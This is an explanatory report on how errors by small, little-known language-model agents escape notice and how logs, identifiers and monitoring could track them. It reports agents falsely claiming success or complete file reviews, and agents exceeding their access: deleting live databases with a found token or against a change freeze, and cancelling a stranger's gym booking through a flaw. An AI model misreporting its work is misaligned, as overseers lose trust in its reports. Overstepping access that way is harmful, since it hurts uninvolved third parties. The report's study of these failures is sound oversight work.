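# Errors by small, little-known language-model agents: why they are hard to track and how they could be monitored

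## What is a small, low-visibility agent?

A language-model agent is software in which a language model, working in a loop, chooses actions that tools carry out. Chatbots use the same kind of text-producing model, but a chatbot returns an answer and leaves a person to decide what to do with it, while an agent sends the email, edits the file or places the order. Well-known companies sell agents as finished products, but the definition used in *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) also covers a home-made script of a few dozen lines. Such a script may belong to a small firm, a hobbyist or a single employee, with no public name and nobody assigned to watch it. When it makes a mistake, people outside the business may never hear about it, and sometimes the business doesn't either.

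### The loop

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) describes an agent as a language model with added resources for planning, memory and tool use. In a hypothetical case, a florist pays a freelance developer to build an agent that answers order emails and updates the stock sheet. The script calls a frontier model, one of the most capable on the market, over the internet and stores no record of its own work.

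The florist receives an email asking for 24 white roses on Friday. The code around the model, which developers call scaffolding, assembles a prompt from the email, the florist's standing instructions and a list of tools for reading the stock sheet, writing to it and sending email. The model outputs text that includes a request to read the row for white roses. The scaffolding finds the request in the text, runs it, adds the result (30) to the prompt and calls the model again. The model then outputs a request to write 6 in the row, which the scaffolding also runs. On the next call, the model outputs a request to email the customer a confirmation, and the scaffolding sends it. The output after that contains no tool request, so the loop stops. A task carried out from start to finish like this is called a run, and the florist's agent makes 500 runs a month.

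In this run, the florist counts roses in bunches of ten, but the column header doesn't mention it. The shop had 300 stems and now has 276, but the sheet shows 6. When another customer writes to ask for three dozen, the agent politely declines, and the roses wilt in the cold room. No error message appears, since every tool worked. A quiet failure is an error that raises no alarm because the run appears to have succeeded.

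### The parties

Even this modest arrangement involves a surprising number of people and companies.

| Party | Role | In the florist's case |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Builds the agent or a component of it | The freelancer, and the company that trained the model |
| Operator | Sets the agent to work | The florist |
| Model provider | Runs a language model and sells access to it | The AI company whose model the script calls |
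| Computing provider | Supplies the hardware | The firm that rents out the server for the script |
| Service provider | Owns the website, database or programming interface on which the agent acts | The companies behind the mailbox and the online spreadsheet |
| User | Gives the agent its instructions | The florist again |
| Affected third party | Bears the consequences without having chosen to use the agent | The customer who wanted three dozen roses |

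Much of this vocabulary comes from *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), with one potentially confusing difference. The paper uses "deployer" for whoever runs an AI system and serves it to users. In practice, this means a company that offers agents, or the models underneath them, as a service. In the paper's terms, the florist is a user and the model provider is the deployer. "Operator" is more useful for small agents because it refers to the person who decided to give the agent the work.

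Each company in the table sees a different part of a run. Chan and colleagues point out that a deployer generally has access to all of its system's outputs, while a service provider knows only about the requests that reach its own service. The spreadsheet company can see that a 30 became a 6, but not the email that led to the change. No one party has all the knowledge needed to spot the mistake, either. The model provider, for example, doesn't know how this florist counts roses. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 prominent agents, similarly notes that when businesses build their own agents on a platform, the platform can't anticipate every setting in which they will use it, and the businesses can't inspect the model.

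Of the people affected by an agent's errors, third parties are the easiest to forget. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon's Kiro agent, assigned to fix a bug in 2025, took one of the company's cloud services offline in mainland China for roughly thirteen hours. The people who lost the service had never dealt with the agent. Amazon is a large operator and had engineers on hand, but a florist's customer who receives a refusal has no particular reason to suspect an error.

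### What "small" can mean

Calling an agent small may mean that it uses a small model, that it makes few runs, that its operator is little known, or that outsiders have little information about it. An agent can easily have one of these properties without the others.

The florist's agent runs rarely and its operator is little known, but it calls a frontier model. Nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues indexed, which are among the most widely used, depend on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families. Anyone with a credit card and a short script can call models from the same families, so the size of an agent's model indicates almost nothing about the size of the operation behind it.

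Suppose a large bank uses a model small enough to run on a single server to sort a million payment queries a month, and pays a team to watch it. *Agent System Operations* (2026), a survey of how organisations keep agents running, notes that an operator running an open model on its own hardware can see the model's internal states, including the raw scores it assigns to candidate words. With a hosted model, the operator sees only inputs and outputs. The bank could therefore watch its small model more closely than the florist could watch a frontier one. The public would still learn nothing about the bank's agent, so an agent can be closely watched by its operator even when little information about it is available outside.

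Well-known agents can also be poorly documented. Staufer and colleagues chose their agents partly for search volume and the market value of the companies behind them, but found no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related fields. For Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, they found no safety evaluation specific to the agent. Their evidence covers public documents as of December 2025, and a company that publishes little may still hold detailed records of what its agents did. An investigator can at least ask the company for those records, whereas in the florist's case there may be no records.

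A "small agent" is one with few runs, few users or a little-known operator, regardless of the size of its model. Low visibility is a separate property that small agents often have. A script that one employee of a famous bank runs without telling the IT department is also a small agent, because it has only one user.

The size of the model does matter in one way, because an operator can run a small enough model on their own machine, without a model provider. Canale and Soulis list other ways an agent can reach a model, including resellers that offer many companies' models through one connection and relays that forward requests under an unrelated web address. Most agents let their user switch between these routes by changing one setting. The florist's developer could move the agent from a hosted model to a local one in a minute, and nobody who dealt with the shop would notice a difference, except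 perhaps in the quality of the replies.

How the operator sets the agent up can matter as much as any of this. Wang and colleagues conclude from 695 documented incidents that a person's chances of spotting, halting or reversing a failure depend largely on how much work the agent does between points of human involvement. If the florist's agent saved its replies as drafts, she would open one saying that the shop was short of white roses, see that there were plenty in the buckets behind her, and fix the sheet. If the same model answered the same email but sent its reply automatically, the mistake would go out before she could catch it.

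### Errors, attacks and deception

This report is about unintended errors, as distinct from misuse and misalignment. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, sorts risks partly by which actor, if any, has bad intent. In misuse, a person directs the system to do harm. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, for instance by giving confident answers that it "knows" to be wrong. This category includes deception, but also learned biases, because the paper uses "know" very broadly. A mistake is harm that the system causes without such knowledge. The florist's roses are a mistake in this sense, as is the paper's example of an agent that runs a power grid and overloads a transmission line because it has no information that the line needs maintenance.

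An attack can also come from someone other than the user. If a stranger hides instructions in an order email, and the agent follows them and gives away a bouquet, the florist has suffered a prompt injection. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) separates such cases from failures that no adversary triggered. Of its 487 publicly disclosed events, 92 involved no adversary, and 87 of those did real harm. It also describes an incident without an attacker in which a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database in July 2025, during a freeze on changes and despite repeated instructions to leave things alone.

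*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) groups errors by the step that went wrong: observation, understanding, decision-making or action. The florist's agent might miss the second line of an email (observation), take bunches for stems (understanding), substitute lilies without asking (decision-making), or write the right number in the wrong row (action). The paper uses these labels to describe behaviour, without claiming that the agent has a human-like mind. It also traces errors to conditions around the agent, such as unclear information. A column header without a unit would be an example.

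Shah and colleagues leave mistakes out of their paper because they expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to work about as well on AI mistakes as on human ones. That seems reasonable for the harms they consider, which are harms to humanity at large, and for organisations that do safety engineering. It applies less well to a flower shop. Nobody tested the florist's agent on a sheet that lists quantities in bunches, and no single error it makes will be serious enough to prompt an investigation.

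Errors and attacks are also hard to tell apart in practice. A 6 in the stock sheet looks the same whether the model misread a unit, a stranger planted an instruction or the florist's assistant mistyped. Telling an error from an attack requires a record of what went into the model before the number changed.

### What "hard to track" involves

Tracking an error breaks down into four tasks, and an operator can manage one while failing at another.

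*Noticing* means somebody realises something went wrong. The agent itself might do this, but *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), which measured noticing separately from recovery in 1,920 trials, found that agents' detection of a faulty tool result depended on whether the fault arrived as an explicit error, and the number 30 is not one. A check on the final result may not help much either. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) argues that a pass-or-fail verdict hides what happened along the way, and describes a run in which the owner lost the only copy of a long experiment. The florist will probably notice the wilted roses but attribute them to a slow week.

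*Linking* means connecting the error to a particular agent. Canale and Soulis observe that agents on employees' computers act with the privileges of the person who runs them. If the florist's agent also uses her login, the spreadsheet's edit history will show her name beside the 6 rather than the agent's.

*Reconstructing* means working out how the error came about. She may be quite sure that the agent changed the row but have no idea why. Ezell and colleagues say an investigator would want logs of the agent's inputs and outputs, documentation of the system and access to it, and details of the tools, including their state before and after the agent used them. For the roses, the useful evidence would be the prompt, the 30 the sheet returned, and any reasoning the model wrote before it asked for the 6.

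*Counting* means grouping the error with others like it. This requires a way to recognise similar cases, which is why Ezell and colleagues want every incident report to give the exact version of the model and system. It also requires a denominator, the total number of runs. If the florist finds one bad run in a month of 500, her known error rate is 0.2 per cent, though the true rate may be higher because quiet failures go uncounted. Kumar and colleagues say that failure rates can't be calculated from their catalogue because it lacks these totals.

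### Visibility

All four tasks depend on visibility, which Chan and colleagues define as "information about where, why, how, and by whom AI agents are used". They distinguish it from explainability, which concerns why a system generated a particular output. To sort out her roses, the florist needs to know that an agent edited the sheet and what information it had at the time, but she doesn't need a theory of neural networks. As in Kolt's comparison with human agents and their employers, an AI agent is likely to have information that the person it works for lacks.

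Chan and colleagues assess three kinds of measure:

- Agent identifiers are marks on an agent's requests or other outputs that show that an agent is involved and, in stronger forms, which one.
- Real-time monitoring is automatic checking of an agent's actions as they happen, with power to flag or stop them.
- Activity logs are stored records of what an agent received and did.

The measures help with different tasks. Monitoring could catch an error in time to stop it, but only if the problem is recognisable on the spot, and the authors think it suits clear rules best. "Never promise more stems than the sheet shows" is a clear rule, and the florist's agent followed it. Identifiers help with linking, and logs help with reconstruction. Monitoring does not require anyone to keep logs, so an operator could have an agent checked all day and still have no record to investigate afterwards.

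Most of their analysis assumes that an agent runs through a deployer, a company that already sees its inputs and outputs and could add the measures without much trouble. The florist's agent has such a deployer as long as it calls a hosted model. If she moved the script and a local model onto a computer in the shop, the only outside companies that could see any of its work would be her email and spreadsheet providers.

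## How many such agents are running, and who counts them?

Nobody appears to have a reliable count of small agents, or of how often they run. Researchers have instead counted things that are easier to find, such as well-known products, public code projects, tools that agents can call, and companies that say they use agents. These counts leave little doubt that agents are spreading quickly, but probably none of them includes the florist's agent.

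### The AI Agent Index

The most detailed public inventory is probably the 2025 AI Agent Index, in which Staufer and colleagues recorded 45 fields of information on each of 30 agents. To be included, an agent had to meet three criteria as of 31 December 2025.

| Test | What an agent needed | The florist's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agency (all of these) | Works with little oversight; makes at least three tool calls unaided; can change things outside the conversation; adapts to new tasks | Fails, because it only handles orders |
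| Impact (any one of these) | 10,000 Google searches, or 20,000 stars on GitHub; a developer worth at least $1 billion; a developer that belongs to a recognised AI industry group or index, or has signed certain safety commitments | Fails all of them |
| Practicality (all of these) | Open to the public; usable without software engineering; suited to general tasks | Fails all of them |

GitHub is a website where programmers store and share code, and a star is roughly a public bookmark. Famous products easily meet the thresholds. Claude Code, the paper's sample entry, drew 348,625 searches in its busiest month, and its developer, Anthropic, was valued at $183 billion.

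Small agents had dropped out before anyone applied these tests. The researchers found candidates by asking the research modes of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for "the most significant AI agents currently available". One prompt told the model to focus on agents with many users, a notable developer or a lot of publicity. This produced 95 candidates, which the tests cut to 30. As a check, the researchers compared their candidates with other lists, including AIAgentsList.com, a directory of more than 600 products. That directory also lists named products, so 30 out of 600 is not the share of all agents that the Index covers.

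An entry in the Index can also stand for any number of working agents. Thirteen of the 30 entries are platforms, such as Zapier and n8n, on which businesses build their own agents. For each platform, the researchers described the most capable agent a customer could readily set up. If the freelancer had built the florist's agent on n8n, it would have been one of an unknown number of agents represented by the n8n entry.

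These limits follow from the Index's deliberate choice to cover fewer agents in more depth. The Index says that its criteria favour established products from well-funded companies, and that smaller or emerging agents may have different patterns of transparency or bring new risks. It was not designed as a census.

### Gaps in the record of well-known agents

The Index has eight safety fields for each agent, and across all agents more than half had no public information. The gaps were largest for business platforms, where 66 per cent of fields were empty, compared with 60 per cent for browser agents and 44 per cent for chat products. This is unfortunate for small operators, because a firm without programmers may well build its agent on a business platform. Only Claude Code had public information in all eight fields.

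The paper lists four agents that have their own system card, a document in which the developer describes a system and how it tested it: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. That count may be too high. One of the paper's case studies puts the number at two, and the safety evidence in the Claude Code entry comes from the system card for Opus 4.5, the underlying model. Testing a model reveals little about what happens once somebody connects it to a mailbox and a stock sheet.

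A missing document doesn't prove that a company did no testing. The researchers gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only 23 per cent responded, with substantive comments on just four of the 30 agents. The Index also has little information on the number of runs. In the Claude Code entry, the field for usage monitoring and statistics records only that users can see how much of the model's working memory they have filled.

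The reliance on GPT, Claude and Gemini models may be more useful for counting. If small agents rely on them to the same extent, a few companies handle most of their traffic, though a fault in one model could then reach many agents at once. But the finding describes 30 prominent products, so it doesn't establish which models hobbyists and small firms use. There are also exceptions, since Chinese developers and the leading AI companies run their own models, according to the same paper.

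The previous edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), set no minimum number of searches or company valuation. It documented 67 systems as of the end of 2024, 18 of them from universities. Only 13 of the 67 had a public safety policy, and six had publicly reported safety testing by outsiders. But 16 of the 18 academic projects had released their code, compared with about half of all the systems. A little-known developer can therefore be more open than a large company, at least among developers who publish their work.

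That last condition excludes most of the agents this report is about. The 2024 edition also left out unnamed systems, narrow ones, and those that were neither open source nor deployed as products. Casper and colleagues expected it to under-represent systems that organisations use internally. They describe the field as highly decentralised and poorly documented, and warn that the existence of an index doesn't mean agents are easy to index. Because of this difficulty, the next edition covered fewer systems in more detail, which was reasonable but made it even less likely to include an agent like the florist's.

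### Traces in public code

Agents that write software are easier to count than most because they often leave traces. A coding agent may sign a code change as co-author, or the project may contain a file of instructions for the agent. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Much?*, searched for traces of 63 coding agents in 128,018 GitHub projects. They checked samples of about 400 files, 400 changes and 400 proposed changes by hand and found very few clear false alarms.

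The same team reported an earlier estimate in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026). A follow-up by Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026), applied the method to projects created after late August 2025.

| Date of the data | Projects | Estimated share using coding agents |
|---|---|---|
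| Mid-October 2025 | GitHub projects | 15–19% |
| February 2026 | 128,018 existing projects | 22.2–28.7% |
| April 2026 | 127,670 existing projects | 26.5–32.9% |
| April 2026 | 12,794 new projects | 71.8–76.2% |

The upper figures include an estimate of agents that left no trace. Among the new projects, 7,680 had agent files, or a setting that kept such files out of the public copy. Of these, 73.23 per cent also contained changes that the researchers could attribute to an agent. Another 1,510 projects had such changes but no files. If agents leave identifiable changes equally often in projects with and without files, those 1,510 are 73.23 per cent of all the projects without files in which an agent worked. That total would be 1,510 / 0.7323, or about 2,062, so an estimated 552 projects had an agent that left neither kind of trace. Ecologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by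 catching fish twice and counting how many turn up both times.

The method assumes that the two kinds of trace are independent, and they may well not be. Someone who keeps an agent's files out of a project might also switch off its signature, which takes one setting in Claude Code. If so, the formula underestimates the number of hidden agents.

Robbes and colleagues suspect that agents wrote some of the changes that appeared to be the work of humans alone. The median such change added 10 lines in the existing projects and 29 in the new ones, and they consider it implausible that people had started writing so much more. The median change with an agent's signature rose less, from 30 lines to 42, whereas it should have grown about as much if young projects simply grow in bigger steps. Unsigned work by agents therefore seems the more likely explanation, though Robbes and colleagues say it needs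 further study.

These figures don't apply to GitHub as a whole, because the samples included only projects with at least 10 stars, 5,000 lines of code and 100 changes. The main sample covers fewer than one in a thousand of GitHub's hundreds of millions of projects, and Robbes and colleagues note that the star requirement alone excludes the vast majority. These requirements could also inflate the result for new projects, since an agent helps a project reach 100 changes quickly.

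In the follow-up, one individual developer had 110 new projects with agent traces, more than Microsoft had in the same sample, and several other individuals were among the heaviest users. A little-known operator can apparently generate as much agent activity as a large organisation.

Counting projects with traces of an agent doesn't give the number of agents or runs, because one person may use the same coding agent in 50 projects and a single project may involve thousands of runs. The florist's script is private and far too short to qualify. Even if the freelancer had published it and it had met the criteria, any traces would come from the coding agent that helped write it, and the agent that answers the florist's email would still be missing from the count.

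### Tools and downloads

Another approach is to count the tools that agents can call. Many developers publish tools through MCP servers, which are programs that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to other software. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, began with 73,338 possible MCP servers from GitHub and a public registry. Removing duplicates, servers with no stars and entries that were not MCP servers left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools.

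The number of public tools grew 36-fold in about a year, from roughly 4,900 in January 2025. Tools that change something, rather than only reading or analysing it, rose from 27 to 65 per cent of downloads between November 2024 and February 2026. This second trend may matter more for errors, because an agent that can only read the florist's stock sheet might misinform her but can't overwrite her numbers.

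Downloads are a loose measure of use. Stein could match only 3,854 of the servers to download records, and a download shows that somebody installed a server but not what they did with it. A developer who sets up a fresh virtual machine every morning may add a download each day, while an agent that works all year from one installed copy adds one, and an agent that uses a server hosted elsewhere adds none. Stein cautions that the data may mostly reflect what developers try out rather than what they use routinely.

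The method is better suited to spotting new kinds of use. In a trial with the UK's financial authorities, it detected a rise in public servers able to make payments, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. A regulator could reasonably start asking questions on that basis without knowing how many agents were making payments. The method reveals less about general-purpose tools, because the download of a browser tool doesn't show which websites an agent will visit. Stein expects the method to stop being useful if agents begin to write their own tools as they need them.

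It already misses private connections. The florist's script calls the spreadsheet company's programming interface directly, without an MCP server. Searching the computer itself could find some private tools, although Canale and Soulis report that their own detector misses servers set up for a single project.

### Asking companies

A survey can find agents that leave no public trace, if someone in the company knows about them. Staufer and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies from mid-2025 in which 62 per cent of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. They add that such figures are prone to conflicts of interest and hype. The wording also covers both a company with one abandoned pilot and one with 10,000 agents in daily use.

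In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, 82 per cent of 418 respondents reported finding agents that their organisations hadn't known about. In another by Salt Labs, the research arm of an API security company, only 12.5 per cent said they could consistently trace an agent's full path. If these answers are even roughly representative, many organisations have no complete list of their agents and couldn't trace one from its instructions to its effects.

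Both figures may be biased. A company that sells monitoring gains when existing monitoring looks inadequate, which can influence the questions it asks, the people it surveys and the result it puts in the headline. A survey about agent security probably also attracts people who already worry about it. The 82 per cent figure is therefore an indication that the problem is common, but not a reliable measure of how common it is.

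A neutral sponsor wouldn't solve the counting problem. The 82 per cent is a share of respondents, so a respondent who found one forgotten script counts the same as one who found 500. Respondents who found nothing may have no unknown agents, or may not have looked. Those who did look can report only the agents they found. The 12.5 per cent is likewise the share of respondents who feel able to trace an agent, not a count of agents. A business with one owner and no IT department is unlikely to be in either sample.

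### The missing denominator

For small agents as a whole, the denominator is the product of three numbers:

total runs = operators × agents per operator × runs per agent

The florist knows all three terms for her own shop. For small agents in general, surveys roughly indicate the share of larger companies that use agents, but the sources above provide no usable figure for the other two terms. If each of the three were guessed, and each guess could be three times too high or too low, the total could be 27 times too high or too low.

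Some of the missing runs would be easier to count than others, because a home-made script that calls a hosted model leaves records with the model's supplier, even if nobody else knows the script exists. Stein cites one figure of this sort from OpenRouter, a marketplace for many companies' models, where by late 2025 tool calling had risen to about 15 per cent of all the text processed. This figure can't be converted into a number of runs or agents, because it is a share of text on one platform and a long run uses far more text than a short one.

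Agents inside organisations are harder to count. The employer might be able to count the ones it approved, but it has little reason to publish the number, and that number would leave out employees' private scripts. Agents that run on local models are the hardest to count. If such an agent also works only on local files, the evidence that it ever ran may exist on only one computer.

Even a clear trend in reported errors is difficult to interpret without a count of how many times the agents ran. Suppose that reports of mistakes by small agents double next year, and that people report the same proportion of mistakes as before. The agents have become more reliable if the number of runs has tripled, but less reliable if it has stayed the same.

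## Why does an error by one small agent go unnoticed?

The number of reported errors depends on how many errors agents make and what share of them people report. For small agents, that share may be tiny. An error is reported only if it leaves a trace and somebody looks at the trace, recognises that something went wrong, links it to the agent, and tells someone outside the business. At a small operator, each of these steps is likely to fail for some errors.

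### The five stages in numbers

Suppose two businesses, a small one like the florist's and a well-staffed one, each run an agent that makes 1,000 errors. Every probability in the table is an assumption.

| Stage | Small operator (assumed) | Errors left | Well-staffed operator (assumed) | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The error leaves a trace | 0.5 | 500 | 0.95 | 950 |
| Somebody looks | 0.3 | 150 | 0.8 | 760 |
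| They recognise an error | 0.5 | 75 | 0.7 | 532 |
| They link it to the agent | 0.4 | 30 | 0.95 | 505 |
| They report it | 0.1 | 3 | 0.5 | 253 |

The probabilities are conditional, meaning that each applies only to the errors that got through the stages above it. The small operator recognises half of the errors that somebody looked at, for example, rather than half of all its errors. Multiplying the five numbers gives the share of errors that end in a report:

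small operator: 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.003

well-staffed operator: 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.95 × 0.5 ≈ 0.253

The well-staffed business reports about 84 times as many errors, even though its advantage at any single stage is at most fivefold. Both agents made the same number of mistakes, but anyone who compared the businesses by their reports would conclude that the well-staffed one had by far the worse agent.

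Fixing one stage would still leave most of the small operator's errors unreported. If all its errors left a trace, it would report 6 instead of 3. If it reported every error it had linked to its agent, it would report 30, and nobody outside would hear about the other 970.

The calculation also assumes that all errors are equally likely to be reported, which they aren't. Suppose instead that 990 of the 1,000 errors are hard to notice and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of reaching a report, while the other 10 are spectacular and each has a one-in-two chance. On average there would be about six reports, five of them about spectacular errors, so people who read them would get a poor idea of what usually goes wrong.

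### Errors that leave little to look at

The 6 in the florist's stock sheet is only a faint trace of the error, because her script keeps no log of what led to it. Some errors leave even less behind because they are failures to act. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested how language models respond to 293 requests for later action, such as a reminder to pay the rent tomorrow morning. In one set-up the model had no tools and ran only when the user wrote to it, so it could not keep any promise to send a reminder.

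The researchers also counted replies such as "Reminder set" when no reminder existed and, when the model had a suitable tool, promises it made without calling that tool. In all these cases, the only trace may be a sentence in a conversation. The user finds out when the reminder doesn't arrive, if at all, since people who need reminders may not notice when one is missing.

Harm can also be spread so thinly that nobody notices it. If the florist's agent wrongly turns away one customer a week, each customer loses a few minutes and buys flowers elsewhere, and the florist's sales fall by less than they would in a rainy week.

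### False reports of success

Even when a record exists, someone needs a reason to check it, and an agent that reports success removes the most obvious reason. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) describes an airline's agent that tells a customer a $686 refund has gone to their card when the airline's database contains no such refund. He calls this false success. It is a common way for agents to fail unnoticed, and researchers can measure it by comparing what an agent reported with what it changed.

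Advani examined 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which a program checks the final state of the database. The agents, built on eight families of models, failed 1,730 times. In 616 of those failures, or 36 per cent, the agent claimed in its closing message that it had completed an action. In another 753, the agent said it couldn't finish or handed the customer over to a person. The remaining closing messages were ambiguous.

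False success accounted for 45 per cent of failures in the airline tasks and 47 per cent in the retail tasks, but only 3 per cent in telecoms, where the simulated customer could check the state of the system independently. Advani does not claim that this checking caused the difference, because only one of the three settings allowed it and that setting produced just 15 false successes. If it did, the florist is at a disadvantage, because her customers can't see the stock sheet.

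He found a higher share in AppWorld, which simulates errands in personal apps such as email, payments and shopping. Agents had recorded success in 75.8 per cent of the 1,879 failed runs that had an explicit recorded result. That figure covers older models, such as GPT-4o, and only agent designs that sometimes admitted failure. The share ranged from 88.2 per cent on the easiest tasks to 70.1 per cent on the hardest. The higher figure could be more relevant to small operators, who may well give their agents mostly easy tasks.

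Agents built on newer models also misreport their work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review collections of files, for instance to audit the security of a billing service. Nothing in the setup was broken, and the files were short enough for every model to take in. A file counted as read if even one line unique to it reached the model, but in 67.9 per cent of 1,140 runs the agent left at least one file unread. In 52.8 per cent of these incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed that the review was complete, and in another 27.5 per cent it didn't mention the gap.

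Smyth and colleagues built their tasks to demand thorough reading, because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so the percentages don't apply to agents in general. They also cite some evidence from ordinary use. In an analysis of 20,574 sessions with coding agents, inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58 per cent of the instances of misaligned behaviour that the analysts found.

Even a person who looks may not recognise the error. Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files, and the agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2 per cent of them, compared with 32.4 per cent for agents that had opened every file. A missing finding is hard to spot in a tidy report, especially for someone who delegated the audit because they couldn't do it themselves. The florist knows roses, so she could recognise the stock error as soon as she compared the sheet with the buckets,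 but she wouldn't have that advantage if the same agent prepared her tax return.

### Does a smaller model make things worse?

Some small operators use small models, to save money or to keep data on their own machines. Researchers usually describe a model's size by its number of parameters, the values it learns in training. Models with 8 to 14 billion parameters can run on a good laptop or a single server, while frontier models are generally much larger. Three of the tests include both small and large models, and their results conflict.

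| What researchers measured | Smaller models | Larger or frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| False claims and empty promises in replies, with no tools available (Tang and colleagues) | 45.9%, four models pooled | 4.4%, one model |
| False success after a tool visibly failed (Zhu and colleagues) | 6.0%, 15.5% and 29.5% | 25.0%, 26.5% and 34.0% |
| Misleading reports among incomplete file reviews (Smyth and colleagues) | 82.5%, one model | 59.0% to 96.2%, eight models |

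The clearest difference is in empty promises, where a model promises an action but doesn't call the tool that would carry it out. Every model sometimes did this. The four models with 8 to 14 billion parameters that Tang and colleagues tested failed about ten times as often as the frontier model, GPT-6.1 Sol, which did well mainly by declining or asking questions. Because GPT-6.1 Sol also judged the replies, including its own, the researchers report its results separately.

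In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) found no such advantage for larger models. They gave six models the record of a tool call that had already failed, such as a web page that didn't load, and examined what each model told the user. Llama 3.1 8B, an old, small model, falsely reported success least often, in 6.0 per cent of replies. Claude Sonnet 5 did so most often, in 34.0 per cent. The test didn't require Llama to choose or use any tools, so the result doesn't mean that it would make a better agent.

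Much of the false reporting in that test also came from prompts that pressured the model. For the three larger models, the rate was 85 per cent when the user demanded a choice between fixed answers, and close to zero when the request was neutral or merely urgent. An order email to a florist is probably closer to the neutral requests.

The small model in the file reviews, Qwen3.8-27B, opened every file in 43 of its 100 runs. That was more often than most of the larger models, but like theirs, most of its incomplete reviews were misleading. Within the Claude family, the share of complete reviews rose from 25 per cent for Sonnet 5 to 47 per cent for Fable 5. But Smyth and colleagues found no effect of capability on how often an incomplete review was misleading, in either the Claude or the GPT family.

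Small models therefore appear to make some errors more often, but these tests don't show that their errors are harder to notice, because none measured whether human readers caught them. Clumsy wording could conceivably make a small model's mistakes easier to spot. A better model may make fewer mistakes in the florist's work but report the remaining ones to her no more reliably.

### A cancelled booking and a deleted database

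Two cases from 2026 show how much the type of error matters. On 10 August, the Australian broadcaster ABC reported that an AI assistant had removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list. The OECD's *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, places the gym in Melbourne.

The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* recounts the ABC's story in more detail. The assistant's user, Andrew, worked for a company that sells AI products. He was running OpenClaw, a free program for running AI agents, with Anthropic's Claude as its model, and asked it to book a popular class. He was fourth on the waiting list when the agent told him over WhatsApp that the gym's system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation. It said it had tested this by cancelling the first person's place, which moved Andrew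 up to third.

Andrew told the agent to put the stranger back, but it couldn't. The gym's software checked users' identities when they booked or joined a waiting list, but not when they cancelled. The stranger would have to rejoin at the back of the queue.

Accounts differ on whether Andrew had prompted this. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) says the cancellation came after he asked the agent to move him up the list, while The Next Web, citing the ABC, says it came before he asked. The security researcher Florian Roth objected that Andrew had asked for something the gym offered no legitimate way to do. Either way, he hadn't asked the agent to remove anyone.

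For the stranger, the chain of stages was almost certain to break. The only visible trace was a missing place on a waiting list, which they might not have checked until the day of the class. They could easily have assumed that they had pressed the wrong button or that the gym had made a mistake, since nothing would have pointed them to an agent. The gym's software may have recorded which account sent the request, but that would have been Andrew's account, so the record wouldn't necessarily have revealed an agent either. According to The Next Web, nobody appears to have contacted the stranger.

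The case became public because circumstances were unusually favorable. The agent plainly described what it had done, and Andrew knew enough to understand the problem. He had the agent report the flaw to the booking software's maker, and he was willing to talk to a journalist. If the agent's message had mentioned only that he had moved up to third place, he would have had no reason to look further.

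The other case involved PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental firms. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates it to 24 April 2026. A coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 in Cursor, a program for writing software, was working on a test version of the company's system. According to Railway, which hosted the database, the agent found an access token, a kind of password for programs, on the user's computer and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live database (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*).

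The business news site TechRound, citing the founder's account, reports that the deletion was a single request that took nine seconds. When rental customers then arrived to collect their cars, staff couldn't match them with bookings. The outage lasted more than 30 hours, according to *AI coding assistant wipes company's entire database and then writes an apology* (Farrant, 2026). Railway eventually recovered the data.

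PocketOS was a small company, yet the agent's error there passed every stage to becoming public. The service stopped, so nobody had to look for a trace, and a car rental clerk could recognise the problem without any technical knowledge. The company knew that an agent had been working on its system, the agent produced an explanation afterwards, and the founder published his account on X.

So an error doesn't go unnoticed just because the operator is small. If the same agent had changed the return date on one booking instead of deleting all of them, PocketOS would probably have had one annoyed customer and one puzzled clerk, like the gym.

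### What a small operator can afford

The easiest measure is to add a few lines to the agent's instructions. Zhu and colleagues had models end their work with four fields, which were status, evidence, limitation and next action. Across the six models, false success fell from 22.8 to 0.8 per cent, and the share of useful replies rose from 74.9 to 98.8 per cent. But the test included only tasks the models couldn't complete, so the results don't show whether the format would make an agent doubt its real successes. The format also depends on the model detecting that something failed. The florist's sheet returned 30 without any error, so her agent could have filled in all four fields and still been wrong.

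Telling the model what it can't do also helps. Tang and colleagues added a short statement that the model ran only when the user wrote and couldn't contact anyone. Failures by the small models then fell by nearly half in cases where no tool could do the job. The equivalent statement had no effect when the model had a scheduler.

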